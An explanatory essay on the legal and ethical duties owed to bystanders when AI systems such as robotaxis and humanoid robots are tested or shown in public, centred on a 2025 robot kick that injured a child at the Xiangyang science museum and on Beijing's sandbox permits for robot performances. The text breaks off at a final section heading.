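# Protecting bystanders when capable AI systems are demonstrated in public

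## Who bystanders are and what demonstrators owe them

A person who orders a driverless ride installs an app, accepts the company's terms and decides to get in. A pedestrian who meets the same car at a crosswalk has done none of that. She may not know that the car has no driver, or that the company is still testing it. If the software fails to detect her, she is also more likely to be badly hurt than the passenger, who has a seat belt and the car's body for protection.

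A bystander is someone whom a demonstration or test can harm but who has not agreed to take part in it, such as a pedestrian near a road test. "Demonstration" here means any showing or trial of a system that can affect outsiders, including rehearsals, trade-show displays and road tests. Spectators are also bystanders when nobody has told them of the risk. For example, people who stop to watch a robot dance in a shopping mall have agreed to see a show, but few have thought about whether its leg could hit them.

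Firework makers, aviators and carmakers put bystanders at risk long before AI existed. The problem has returned because developers now show and test AI systems among the general public. Humanoid robots perform in museums and at trade fairs. Robotaxis, which carry passengers without a human driver within set areas and conditions, run on city streets. AI agents are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction. When developers test them on the open internet, the bystander may be the owner of a distant server who never learns that a test took place. Demonstrators' duties to outsiders are partly legal and partly ethical. The law mostly deals with injuries after they happen, and the ethical dispute is about consent.

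### Liability to an injured bystander

In the United States and other common-law countries, an injured bystander would usually sue for negligence. She must first show that the company owed her a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to others. A company that runs a walking robot in a mall owes this duty to the shoppers around it, whether or not they bought or signed anything. She must then show breach, meaning that the company took less care than a reasonable operator would have, for example by leaving out a barrier or ignoring a fault that had appeared in rehearsal. Finally, she must show that the breach caused her injury, so the claim fails if the robot would have fallen on her despite every sensible precaution.

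It is hard for an outsider to prove that a company was careless, because the company controls the software and logs and employs the engineers who can read them. Strict liability removes that burden by making a party responsible for the harm it causes, whether or not it was careless. American courts impose it on people who carry on "abnormally dangerous" activities, and a case about a fireworks accident shows how judges decide which activities qualify.

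On July 4, 1987, a mortar tipped over during a public display at the fairgrounds in Puyallup, Washington. Its shell flew 500 feet parallel to the ground and exploded near the crowd, setting Danny Klein's clothes on fire and seriously injuring his eyes. Klein and his wife blamed a careless setup. The contractor, Pyrodyne, blamed a shell that had detonated inside its tube. The explosion had destroyed the evidence either way. The Washington Supreme Court, in *Klein v. Pyrodyne Corp* (1991), held the company strictly liable after weighing six factors from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American injury law:

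- whether the activity carries a high degree of risk;
- whether the resulting harm is likely to be great;
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk;
- whether the activity is in common use;
- whether it suits the place;
- whether its value to the community outweighs its dangers.

Four of the six factors counted against fireworks because the risk was high, the harm could be severe, care could not remove the danger, and few people put on such displays. The other two favored Pyrodyne, since organizers can seat a fairground audience at a distance and Americans have long valued fireworks on the Fourth of July. Pyrodyne also argued that a firm could eliminate the high risk by following the state's safety regulations, but the court replied that the regulations only reduce it. An organizer who meets every condition of a license can therefore still owe damages.

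The same court had reached the opposite result for aircraft. A plane still awaiting federal certification of its modified fuel system ran out of fuel in 1984 and crash-landed in West Seattle. According to LexPlug's case summary, *Crosby v. Cox Aircraft Company*, the court required proof of negligence for damage on the ground because it did not consider modern aviation abnormally dangerous. A driverless test car is probably more like the plane than the fireworks, since driving is common and roads are the place for it. An injured pedestrian could answer that very few people run experimental cars. Judges find it hard to decide which activities are abnormally dangerous. In another case, the Washington Court of Appeals found that an activity was, but still ruled on the remaining claims in case the higher court disagreed.

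Strict liability also applies to defective products. In 1962 a nearly new Rambler station wagon apparently dropped its drive shaft, swerved across the road and hit Anna May Waters's car. In *Elmore v. American Motors Corp.* (1969), the California Supreme Court allowed Waters to sue both maker and dealer without proving carelessness, even though she had bought nothing from the carmaker. The court added that bystanders deserve, if anything, more protection than buyers, who can inspect a car and choose a reputable brand. Someone injured at a demonstration would still have to prove a defect. The doctrine also applies to articles that a manufacturer places on the market, so it may not cover a prototype that a company owns and operates itself.

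Companies often protect themselves with a waiver, a contract term by which the signer gives up claims in advance. A related defense, assumption of risk, applies when the injured person knew of a danger and chose to face it. Both defenses depend on the injured person's own choice, so a robotaxi passenger who taps "agree" cannot sign away the claims of a cyclist in the next lane. Even a contract with the buyer gives a maker limited protection when a product is defective. In *Elmore*, the California Supreme Court cited earlier rulings that a maker may not define its own responsibility for such products.

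A company would do better to argue that a pedestrian accepted some danger by going out on the road. *How does the method change what we measure?*, a study of moral choices in traffic dilemmas, states the common view that walkers, cyclists and drivers consent to a level of risk that depends on what they do. It is much less obvious that they consent to the risk from an unfinished machine.

### Road tests as experiments without consent

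Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Benefit*, treat road testing as research on people who never enrolled. They quote an Uber engineer who compared the company's vehicles to "a science experiment," and they take the comparison literally. One of Uber's test cars killed the pedestrian Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The Common Rule, the US regulation that protects human subjects in federally funded studies, defines research as a systematic investigation designed to produce generalizable knowledge, and road testing fits that definition. The rule does not bind most road tests, because private companies pay for them, and it is unclear whether a passer-by would count as a "human subject" under its wording. Goedicke and colleagues use it as a source of widely accepted norms. They argue that the research exposes passers-by to risk whether or not the regulation counts them as human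 subjects.

The norms come from the Belmont Report, the American statement of research ethics on which the Common Rule draws. Respect for persons normally requires informed consent. Riders can give it before they get in, but no company can obtain it from everyone its cars will pass. Beneficence requires researchers to keep risks low and to pursue only work whose benefits outweigh its harms. Companies that hide what they learn about dangerous road situations violate this principle, because their competitors then have to expose the public to the same dangers again to discover them. Justice requires burdens and benefits to be shared fairly. During testing, the people near the cars bear the risk while the companies gain most of the knowledge.

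Emergency medicine raises the same consent problem, because ambulance crews treat unconscious or delirious patients who cannot consent to trying a new device. US rules allow research on such patients without presuming consent. An ethics board reviews each study and can approve it subject to safeguards, including consultation with representatives of the community where the research will take place and public disclosure of the results. Goedicke and colleagues argue that a public authority's approval of road tests can similarly serve as a kind of community consent, provided the authority knows what it is approving. They would therefore require companies to share detailed data on their test driving, and more of it after crashes, near-crashes and disengagements (moments when the automated system hands back or loses control). Sharing this data would also bring some of the safety benefit sooner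 to the people who bear the risk now.

The analogy with emergency medicine is weaker than it looks, because an unconscious patient needs treatment and may gain from the experimental one, while a pedestrian needs nothing from the car. A pedestrian is also able to give or refuse consent, but there are too many pedestrians to ask. Data sharing doesn't give them a choice either, as Goedicke and colleagues concede when they call it an imperfect proxy for informed consent. It is also hard to say which community should decide. The California Public Utilities Commission, a state agency, ruled on whether driverless cars could carry paying passengers in San Francisco, and one resident complained to it that the companies answered to no city authority.

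That comment is one of 325 that residents sent to the commission between February 2020 and August 2023. Nordhoff (2023) analyzed them in *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)*. Several residents call themselves "guinea pigs" or "lab rats," and one objects to being "an unwilling participant in their beta testing." Another predicts that if the cars ever become safe, the credit will belong to the thousands of San Franciscans the companies put in harm's way, who will receive nothing.

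It is harder to say how widely residents shared this complaint. Nordhoff's keyword count found 25 sentences, out of 2,283, on the lack of public say in the trials and the unequal spread of their risks and profits. It found 76 on near-misses and other conflicts, and another 76 on being unable to make eye contact with a driverless car. The method undercounts because a sentence had to contain at least two of the chosen keywords. It found no sentences on illegal driving, for example, although Nordhoff quotes several comments about it. People who write to a regulator are also not a representative sample of a city's residents. Some wrote in favor, including a cyclist whom drivers had hit more than once. He felt much safer around driverless cars because they stopped fully at stop signs and gave him room.

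### Ordinary drivers do not ask either

That cyclist's letter raises the obvious objection. Human drivers speed, look at their phones and kill people, and they don't ask neighborhoods for consent. If imposing risk without consent makes road testing wrong, it seems to make all driving wrong.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, shows why consent cannot be the whole answer. If everyone had to agree to every risk that others impose on them, any resident could veto anyone else's car, and the driver could veto the resident's coal stove in return. The result would be "a society of stalemates." Saying that the right against harm no longer applies below some small probability doesn't solve the problem either. Robert Nozick, whose work Hansson discusses, pointed out that stealing a penny violates the owner's rights, so a theory of rights that recognizes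 no minimum harm has no principled way to set a minimum probability of harm. The problem is still unsolved, and *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (2024) tries to solve it by changing the notion of risk rather than the notion of rights.

Simply adding up the benefits and harms does not work either. Hansson imagines a gas leak in a chemical plant. The managers can send in a repairman, who has a 0.9 chance of dying, or vent the gas and expose each of 10,000 neighbors to a 0.001 chance of dying. Sending the repairman leads to fewer expected deaths (0.9, compared with 10 from venting the gas). Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send him, because it matters who bears the risk and who makes that decision.

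Hansson's own proposal starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by others, and he revises a series of rules to work out when other considerations override it. A rule that allowed any risk with a larger benefit to somebody would let a firm endanger one person to enrich another. A rule that required the benefit to go to the person at risk would stop traffic, since a stranger's driving does nothing for her. A rule of reciprocity allows ordinary driving, because you may expose me to the risk from your car if I may expose you to the risk from mine. Hansson then widens the exchange to cover different kinds of risk across a whole society. He also adds a requirement of fairness, because a system can benefit a class of workers slightly while exposing them to nearly all the danger. Under his final rule, any risk imposed on a person must be "part of an equitable social system for risk-taking that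 works to her advantage." Someone therefore has to justify exposing this particular person to the risk, as well as show that it is worthwhile overall.

Hansson's rule fits test fleets less well than it fits ordinary drivers. A company puts hundreds of cars on the road, and pedestrians impose no similar risk in return. They benefit only later, if driverless cars turn out to crash less often than human drivers. That benefit could be large, and Lundgren, Hansson and Belin (2021), in *Self-Driving Vehicles*, warn that a low tolerance for accidents may delay systems that would substantially reduce risk. The rule therefore leaves room for road tests. But the prospect of safer streets is little compensation for someone a car injures this year, so the company needs to offer something more in the meantime.

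People also know less about a test car's risks than an ordinary car's. Regulators and insurers have long records of human crashes, but a new driving system's crash rate is one of the things the test is meant to measure. A software decision also affects the whole fleet, while a human driver's bad habits affect one car. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, discusses a patent for a car that, when driving between a truck and a small car, shifts toward the small car, presumably because hitting it would do less damage. Each shift is trivial, but over millions of miles, drivers of small cars would have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer, a transfer of risk "without anyone's consent," as Goodall puts it.

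People also differ in how easily they can get away. A passenger can cancel the ride, and a visitor who knows that a robot might fall can stand further back. A resident whose street is on a test route would have to stay indoors. One of the San Franciscans in Nordhoff's collection wrote that the cars moved in packs and were hard to get away from. People whose systems an AI agent contacts have even less chance, because they usually can't tell beforehand that it will contact them.

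These replies show that the argument "drivers don't ask either" is not enough to justify road tests, though they do not prove that the tests are wrong. The case for special protection is strongest when the benefit goes to other people, the danger is poorly understood and bystanders cannot leave.

### What can stand in for consent

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), Ibo van de Poel calls a technology experimental while people have little operational experience with it. He argues that introducing such a technology into society amounts to a social experiment, whether or not anyone calls it one. *Editors' Overview*, which surveys the debate, reports the philosopher Peter Kroes's doubt that the scientific notion of control keeps its usual meaning in such settings. If he is right, the word "experiment" overstates the control of the people in charge, who have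 less than a laboratory scientist does, and this gives bystanders a reason to want more safeguards.

Van de Poel does not think individual consent can be the main safeguard. It can work where organizers know who their subjects are, as under the European Union's consent rule for real-world AI tests, but a new technology may affect people nobody can list in advance. Asking all of them would give each a veto, and the information a sensible person would want before agreeing may not exist yet. Two engineering ethicists, Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger, suggested consent by proxy, from a group whose members share the same interests and exposure. Van de Poel asks whether the group must be unanimous, which would again give each member a veto, or whether a majority is enough, in which case the outvoted have not consented.

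He instead draws on the codes that govern experiments on human beings, including the Nuremberg Code and the Common Rule, and adapts their requirements into 16 conditions for new technology. The organizers should first exhaust other reasonable ways of learning about the risks. They should contain the danger as far as they reasonably can, scale up gradually, monitor what happens and be willing to stop. A democratically legitimate body should approve the experiment. The people exposed should be informed, have some influence over how it runs and be able to withdraw, and vulnerable people should get extra protection or be left out. Where harm is irreversible, the organizers should compensate. The withdrawal condition is hard to meet on a public street, because a pedestrian cannot drop out of a road test. In practice, only the authority that approved the test can withdraw on her behalf.

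Three kinds of protection put much of this list into practice. The first is the permit, which a public authority grants in advance and can make conditional, suspend or take back. It is the nearest thing to van de Poel's collective approval. The Washington State Legislature's *Session Laws, 1951* (1951) let the state fire marshal make rules on permits for supervised public fireworks displays, and let local governments ask for a bond or liability insurance. By the time of the Puyallup accident, a pyrotechnician needed $1 million of insurance for each event and a license, which required passing a written exam and having helped to fire at least six public displays. A permit protects people only if the holder follows its conditions. Klein alleged that Pyrodyne had not buried its mortar tubes properly, had given the local government no diagram of the site and had supplied no crowd monitors.

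An exclusion zone is an area that bystanders, or the system itself, may not enter while the system is operating. It may be marked by a rope around a stage or a map boundary that a robotaxi will not cross. For software, it may be a test environment with no connection to outside networks, so that a program under test cannot affect outsiders. A good zone makes consent unnecessary, because the people outside it are not at risk. Its size must be based on what the machine can do when it fails. The mortar at Puyallup, which should have sent its shell upward, sent it 500 feet sideways. Zones suit stages and launch sites, but they are of little use when a car's makers want to find out how it behaves among pedestrians.

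Prior testing, the first of van de Poel's conditions, means trying the system in simulation, in a laboratory or on a closed track before exposing the public to it. Companies have more reason to skimp on this condition than on the others, because careful testing costs them money. In *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam (2024) score a test by its expected information gain minus its expected ethical harm and expected cost. A live test on public roads can score well if the developer undercounts harm to strangers. Gupta and colleagues report proposals to make companies do more prior testing, for example by requiring a car to pass a vision test, in which it must recognize other cars and pedestrians, before it goes on the road.

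Even diligent testing misses problems. Microsoft ran user studies and stress tests on its chatbot Tay before releasing it on Twitter in 2016, but withdrew it within 24 hours because a weakness the tests had missed led it to post offensive words and images. Events on the street are no easier to predict. Goedicke and colleagues recall that one of Google's cars once encountered a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck with a broom, and they doubt that any plausible simulation would have included her.

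## The child kicked by a robot at the Xiangyang science museum

On the morning of November 12, 2025, a kindergarten in Xiangyang, in the central Chinese province of Hubei, took its children to the local science museum. At about 10:15 they were standing around a humanoid robot that a staff member was steering. The robot came closer, took two steps forward, raised a leg and spun. A five-year-old girl stood still, and the robot's foot hit the left side of her upper lip and knocked her down. This account comes from her mother, Ms. Wang, who watched the museum's surveillance video several times and described it in *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026), a report by the Nanjing news service Ziniu News (紫牛新闻).

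The kick knocked out two of the girl's milk teeth and damaged her gums, causing two more to fall out during treatment. The emergency doctors hesitated to close the wound until someone found a fine enough thread, and it took three stitches. By the summer of 2026 she had had five laser sessions for the scar, which still shows. Her mother said that she had lived mostly on liquid food for more than half a year, with fevers from inflamed gums, and that doctors could not yet say whether her adult teeth would come through normally.

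The robot came from Unitree, a Chinese company whose humanoids have danced on the national Spring Festival television gala. The operator worked for Anda Chuangzhan, a Hefei company that builds science museums and runs this one under contract. The case became widely known only in late August 2026, more than nine months after the injury.

### A rehearsal with children around it

A museum manager, Ms. Xiao, told reporters that the robot was still in training and rehearsal, and that the visit program included no public show. She said the operator, a full-time Anda employee stationed at the museum, had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly. Local officials gave much the same account in *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应* (2026), a report in Guangzhou's Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报), saying that staff were debugging and rehearsing an act that had not yet opened.

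Ms. Wang says that watching the robot perform was the whole theme of the outing. She also pointed to a September 2025 promotional video in which the museum's director invited the public to "dance with robots." The museum answered that the robots in the video were rented and that it later bought the one that kicked her daughter. Her more serious complaint is that the hall had no hard barrier, no warning line, no attendant close by and no safety notice suited to small children. The museum did not dispute the missing barrier in its published replies. The family repeatedly asked for the operator's qualifications and training records, the robot's operating logs and any investigation report, but nobody had produced them by late August.

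Calling the event a rehearsal does little to excuse the museum, because the danger to a child depends on how far the robot's leg reaches, how fast it moves and where she is standing, none of which changes in a rehearsal. Reporters did not name the model. For scale, Unitree's small G1 weighs about 35 kilograms and has a leg 0.6 meters long, according to a university equipment listing, XJTLU's *宇树G1教育机器人*. If a robot of that size takes two steps before it kicks, it can hit someone who looked well clear a moment earlier.

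A rehearsal may even be more dangerous than a demonstration, since the operator is still learning how much room each move needs. It is a form of prior test and should take place in an empty hall. If the exhibit was not yet open, the museum could also have protected the class simply by keeping the children out until it was. The humanoid exhibit formally opened on December 12, a month after the injury.

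### Nine months of negotiation

At first the parties agreed to treat the girl and talk about compensation afterwards. They drafted a mediation agreement under which Anda would pursue an insurance claim, but the family did not sign it. By late August the parents had paid about 13,000 yuan in medical bills, of which Anda had reimbursed about 5,000.

Once the first course of laser treatment was over, the parents wanted a single final payment. They put the total cost at more than 420,000 yuan, including travel, lost work and future repairs to the scar and teeth. They then cut their claim to 150,000 yuan, a little over $20,000, and offered to give up all later claims in return for payment. The museum objected that some of the surgery and dental implants the parents had listed might never be necessary, and asked for an outside assessment. But Ms. Wang said that assessors in the province had stopped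 pricing future treatment in 2024 and now only list it, and the museum said that one institution it consulted did not take on such work.

At a meeting on August 8, 2026, Anda offered the family 20,000 yuan on top of medical costs. It called the money "humanitarian assistance" rather than compensation, so paying it would not mean accepting blame. Ms. Wang estimated that the sum would cover about one trip to Shanghai for a consultation and a laser session, and she expected several such trips over the next three years. The family refused, and Anda suggested that they sue.

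紫牛新闻 published its report on August 23. On August 27, Anda announced a settlement and said it would keep the details private for now. Local officials added that the parents were satisfied and that the museum had promised a full review of its safety risks. The publicity seems to have led to the settlement after nine months of unsuccessful talks, although none of the parties has said so. Meanwhile, the robot shows, scheduled to run until August 30, continued with a Unitree machine that danced and made simple gestures.

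### Who was liable under the Civil Code

Because the parties settled, no court ruled on who was to blame. Book Seven of the National People's Congress' *Civil Code of China* (2020) contains the rules a judge would have applied. Article 1165 makes fault the default basis for liability, much like negligence in American law.

Anda's position was the weakest. Under Article 1191, an employer is liable for harm an employee causes in the course of his work, and can recover the money from the employee only if he acted intentionally or with gross negligence. The museum had already said publicly that Anda's operator misjudged the distance.

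The museum pointed to its contract, which made Anda the "first responsible party" for safety on site. Article 1193 partly supports that argument, since a party that hires a contractor is not normally liable for harm the contractor does, unless it chose or instructed the contractor badly. But under Article 1198 the managers of public premises owe visitors a separate duty to keep them safe, and hiring a contractor does not remove it. If someone else causes the injury, a manager who neglected this duty bears "supplementary" liability, which is secondary to that of the person who did the harm. The manager can recover whatever it pays from that person.

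Lawyers differ on how large the museum's share of liability would be. Luo Sikai, quoted in the Yicai business news report *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？* (胡, 2026), considers Anda directly liable and the museum only supplementarily liable. Zhang Li, a professor of civil law quoted in the Legal Daily investigation *机器人租赁纠纷频发，责任如何认定* (法治日报, 2026), put more weight on the venue. He said that when an accident happens mainly because of the site, for instance because the organizer put up no fence, the organizer usually carries the main responsibility. The distinction matters less at Xiangyang than it would in a shopping mall, because Anda both employed the operator and ran the hall. Anda is probably liable for failures in both roles, and the museum for a share if it supervised Anda poorly.

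Two articles could apply to the kindergarten. Article 1199 covers injuries to children too young to have legal capacity, which in China means under eight, while they are in a kindergarten's care. The kindergarten is liable unless it can prove that it fulfilled its responsibilities. Article 1201, which fits better here, covers injuries that an outsider causes. The outsider is liable first, and the kindergarten has supplementary liability if it failed in its management. A court would want to know why the children were within the robot's reach and whether the teachers had asked what it would do.

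Unitree would be liable only if the robot was defective. Articles 1202 and 1203 allow an injured person to claim against the manufacturer or the seller, and they cover bystanders as the *Elmore* rule does. The family could have argued that a robot sold for use among crowds should not kick when someone is in range, or that Unitree gave buyers too little warning. The museum blamed operator error, which would make a defect less likely. It is also unclear who programmed the kick. Science museums often buy Unitree machines and have them adapted for performances, according to *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应* (2026), an article in the magazine China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊). When a reporter asked Anda whether it had modified this one, the company said only that it provides operating services.

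The operating logs might have settled that question. The People's Daily (人民日报) article *孩子在餐厅跑动，被送餐机器人撞倒受伤，责任算谁的？* (2026) reports that people who cannot gather such evidence themselves may ask the court to collect it, under an opinion on AI disputes that the Supreme People's Court issued in September 2026, too late for this family. Police determine who was at fault after a car crash, but Luo points out that robot accidents usually have no such neutral investigator, so the injured person has to go to court.

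The defendants would have had a weak argument that the girl accepted the risk. Article 1176 limits the claims of people who voluntarily join a risky recreational activity, but only against fellow participants, and organizers keep their safety duties. Article 1173 allows a court to reduce damages when the victim was also at fault, but the girl was standing still on a kindergarten outing. By contrast, a court in Chaozhou made a restaurant pay only half the loss after a delivery robot knocked down a running child under four in 2024. The restaurant could not prove that it had kept the place safe, but the child's guardian had not kept watch either.

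The family's difficulty was how much compensation they could get. Article 1179 covers treatment, rehabilitation, nursing, transport and lost earnings, and Article 1183 adds compensation for serious mental distress. But according to Fa Liangrui, a lawyer who commented on the case, courts usually leave out future treatment if its cost can't yet be determined, and the victim claims again after paying for it. If the parents had sued, they might have received less than 150,000 yuan at first and had to keep returning to court for years.

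### Other robot shows in 2026

The press reported several similar accidents in 2026, but the accounts vary in quality. In a collision at a Chengdu mall, a robot about 1.6 meters tall left its set path, according to 中国新闻周刊. Witnesses in Asia Business Daily's *Falling and Colliding* say the elderly victim was trying to get out of its way. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536*, an entry in a public catalogue of harms involving AI, covers a kick at an amusement park in Urumqi. In *机器人双节“上岗”成流量担当*, the Hunan victim describes her accident to 母 (2026), a Beijing Daily reporter. The evidence for the other two cases is thinner and consists mainly of AI-generated summaries in the incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organization: OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026) and OECD's *Robot Malfunction at Chinese University Event Leads to Unintended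 Physical Contact*.

| Place and date (2026) | Harm | Barrier | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mall in Chengdu, February | Elderly spectator fell; soft-tissue bruising | No physical barrier | Robot left its set path and moved toward the crowd |
| Mall in Shaanxi, March | Robot's arm hit a child in the face | Not reported | Robot did not detect the child and went on dancing |
| University in Xi'an, April | No injury; robot hugged a student | Not reported | Signal interference from drones |
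| Amusement park in Urumqi, June | Kick to a boy's abdomen; not serious | No hard barrier | Spinning kick close to children; exact cause not established |
| Mall in Hunan, about September | Cut to a mother's nose, likely to scar | No hard barrier | Robot walked toward the audience and fell; reason unknown |

An accident in Linyi, Shandong province, is the clearest example of how a dance or martial-arts act can injure someone. In March 2026, four humanoids were performing on a mall stage behind warning tape, and staff told people several times to stay back. Some children climbed over the tape to touch the robots, and a robot performing a martial-arts sequence hit one boy with its leg. Liu Xiaocheng, whose rental company paid the boy's medical costs, told 法治日报 that a robot cannot promptly stop a routine once it has received the command.

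The operator chooses a move on a remote control, and the robot then runs through a programmed series of joint movements. Unless the robot can detect people and react in time, it continues the series even if a child steps close. Zhou Di, an engineer quoted by 胡, says that detection is unreliable in a crowd because people block the sensors and children run about unpredictably. Many shows also run the robot at full force and range of movement for effect.

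Pressing an emergency stop might not help either. In *机器人出事故谁担责？* (胡, 2026), Zhu Haifeng of the testing company TÜV SÜD warns that a humanoid may fall over when it stops suddenly, and that anyone who runs up to press the button takes a further risk. Many models have no such button. The dependable way to protect spectators is therefore to clear everyone out of the robot's reach before giving the command, and to keep them out.

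This explains the kicks better than it explains the incidents in Chengdu and Hunan, where the robots walked toward the audience and nobody has established why. An empty space in front of the stage gives some protection against a wandering robot, but the barrier also has to be strong enough to stop it. Tape is too weak for this, since it did not stop the children in Linyi.

These reports are not enough to calculate an injury rate. Nobody has published a count of shows, though there are clearly many. One rental platform, Qingtianzu, says it put on nearly 200 performances with almost 1,000 robots in the first week of October 2026 alone. The number of injuries is just as uncertain. A former rental operator told Hu that colleagues' robots had bumped into children, but such minor knocks rarely make the news, and even the Xiangyang kick took nine months to do so. Insurers have almost no past claims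 from which to estimate the risk, and Zhang wants accident reporting to be mandatory for humanoids in public places.

### A cheap business that runs on self-discipline

The number of shows has grown because robots have become cheap. A leading maker's humanoid sold for 99,000 yuan in 2025, and some newer models cost less than 10,000. Customers can rent one for a few hundred to a few thousand yuan a day. The research firm iiMedia estimated China's robot rental market at about 1 billion yuan in 2025 and forecast more than 10 billion for 2026. By April 2026 the country had about 153,000 companies with some connection to robot rental, 38,200 of which registered during 2025.

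An amusement park manager, given the pseudonym Huang Nan, told 中国新闻周刊, "If you can afford one, you can do it." Operators need no license, and a quick learner can master the controls in an hour or two. Huang's park is fairly strict. It allows only four trained staff to operate the robots, bans large or fast movements while children are interacting with them, and moves the crowd back before any big move. Each performance has a safety attendant as well as an operator. But there is no common standard for judging whether this is enough, and Huang says the trade's usual precautions, such as a stage, a rope or an age limit, depend entirely on self-discipline.

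Self-discipline is particularly weak at rented shows because two businesses share responsibility for safety. The rental company brings the robot and often an operator, while the venue usually looks after the crowd. Liu says his contracts specify the payment and the length of the performance but seldom who is responsible for an accident. Rental companies often cover the full cost of an accident to keep the customer. That helps the injured person, but it gives the venue little reason to buy a fence.

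Some rental companies check the floor and the movement of visitors before they accept a booking, but they have to compete with companies that skip the check. A parent watching from the front row cannot tell whether the company did the check. In August 2026, Beijing's economic development zone began a trial permit scheme for robot performances, with registered safety staff and controls on how each show is run.

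## Beijing's permit for robot performances

The Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area, also called Yizhuang, runs that scheme. The district is in the southeast of the city and has more than 300 robotics and smart-manufacturing companies. On August 20, 2026, during the World Robot Conference, its officials admitted three companies to a regulatory sandbox for robot performers. In a regulatory sandbox, an authority lets a product operate under supervision although existing rules do not fit it.

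The rules did not fit robot performances because they were written for human performers. In People's Daily's *北京经开区创新举措助力机器人表演规范化* (2026), Huang Hai, an official in the zone's approval bureau, said that robot companies could not tell what would count as compliance and that officials had no standard to judge them by. Zhu Dehang, co-founder of Shouxing Technology, one of the three companies, told the Beijing News for *全国首个，具身机器人演出“试错空间”落地北京经开区* (2026) that companies had been unsure about content review, performing qualifications and venue management.

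Officials in the zone can now treat an approved robot as a member of the cast. This gives companies a legal way to put robots on stage, but safety is a separate problem. Rules written for human dancers did not have to cover a performer that keeps going when a child runs onto the stage, because a human dancer notices the child.

### From application to exit approval

The zone issued a general plan for sandboxes in June 2026 and applied it first to robot and virtual performers. The procedure has five steps:

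1. The company applies to enter. Only businesses under the zone's jurisdiction are eligible, according to Science and Technology Daily's *北京经开区“沙盒审批”助力新兴产业合规发展* (2026).
2. Officials check whether it meets the entry conditions, which cover its credit record, its intellectual property, the stability of its technology and its ability to control risks.
3. The company begins a trial. It holds a certificate of admission instead of a formal license, and Beijing Youth Daily's *北京经开区在新业态审批监管领域再次迈出开创性步伐* (2026) adds that it may operate only within a limited scope and period.
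4. Officials supervise the company throughout the trial.
5. The company applies to leave the sandbox. If it has completed the trial and passes a final check, it can obtain an ordinary operating license.

The three acts pose different risks. Shouxing's lifelike robot dances and interacts with people. Zhongke Huiling has a band of four full-size, two-legged robots that play real instruments. Akapani uses a version of Unitree's G1 that dances in formation and has more than 20 custom moves. A robot standing at a drum kit is less likely to kick someone than one in a dance formation, so a reviewer needs to look at the act as well as the machine.

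### The conditions for each show

Even with the certificate, the company must file the plan and content of each show for review beforehand. A trained safety operator must be present to watch the robot and stop or override it if needed. Cameras send live video to the zone's officials, who also receive the robot's location and operating data. Their software raises an alert when it detects something abnormal. At fixed venues, an electronic fence is supposed to keep the robot inside the performance area.

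The zone's announcement, *全国首个具身机器人演出“沙盒审批”试点落地北京经开区* (2026), lists three companies, seven robots, 14 full-time safety operators and 16 cameras at launch, with capacity to monitor 16 shows at once. Two safety operators per robot is a generous ratio that would allow one to steer while the other watches the crowd, although the announcement does not require that division of labor. In the Xiangyang kicking incident, the person who misjudged the distance was also steering the robot, which shows why dividing the work matters.

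The zone also keeps a register that links each robot to a company and named safety operators, and companies must retain their data. The Xiangyang family spent months asking for the operator's training records and the robot's logs. After an accident in the pilot, officials should already know who was responsible for the robot and have a record of what it did. But the published rules don't mention a right for injured spectators to see that record, so they might still need a court's help to get it.

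### What the conditions do for spectators

Several of the conditions have little to do with physical safety. Beijing Daily's October article on robot shows, which described the Hunan accident, lists six subjects of review: the company's legal compliance, the robot's own safety, the safety of its "expression," network and information security, safety at the venue, and the ability to perform. "Expression" apparently means what the robot says and shows to an audience. Huang adds that reviewers consider whether the company has a long-term development plan. That question serves the zone's industrial policy, and the check on intellectual property probably does too.

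The credit check may help an injured spectator indirectly by keeping out companies that could not pay her. But the published conditions do not require liability insurance, which Washington State required for the fireworks at Puyallup. They also do not require a hard barrier, set a minimum distance from the audience or ban particular moves. Officials could still impose all of these when they review a show's plan, but they have not published their criteria, so an outsider cannot tell whether they would approve a spinning kick two meters from the front row.

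Supporters say the sandbox contains risk. When the zone admitted its first virtual performer in June, Beijing Youth Daily's *数字艺人获颁“沙盒审批”证明* (2026) said that risks stay isolated inside the sandbox during a trial. This reasonably describes a virtual idol on a screen, but spectators at a robot show are in the same space as the robot and exposed to its risks. The pilot meets some of van de Poel's conditions for social experiments, because it starts small and officials monitor it. The published requirements omit his condition that the people exposed be informed, and a family in the audience may not know that it is watching a trial.

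### When the robot falls or a child walks in

An electronic fence is a software boundary, typically enforced by a program that compares the robot's position with a map and reacts when the robot reaches the edge. The zone has not explained whether its fence halts the robot or only alerts a person, or how accurately the system locates a robot indoors. A fence that halts the robot would help prevent accidents like those in Chengdu and Hunan, where robots walked toward the audience. It might also have helped in Xiangyang, if the robot's two steps toward the girl had crossed the boundary.

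A robot that stays inside such a fence can still fall across it. If a robot 1.6 meters tall topples at the edge, it can hit someone about 1.6 meters outside. Zhu Haifeng of TÜV SÜD warned that an emergency stop may itself cause a fall. The empty space between the fence and the front row should therefore be at least the robot's height plus the distance it travels before stopping. For a robot that walks at 1 meter per second and takes half a second to react, that is about 2.1 meters, not counting an outstretched arm.

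An electronic fence that tracks only the robot gives no warning when a child walks into the performance area, so someone has to see the child. An official watching a video feed must notice her, decide what to do and reach the venue's staff, which takes too long when a kick lasts about a second. The safety operator is closer, but can do little if the robot cannot stop its routine promptly. Only a physical barrier and an attendant keep the child out. The electronic fence is useful as a second layer of protection if the robot leaves its area.

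### Shows outside the pilot

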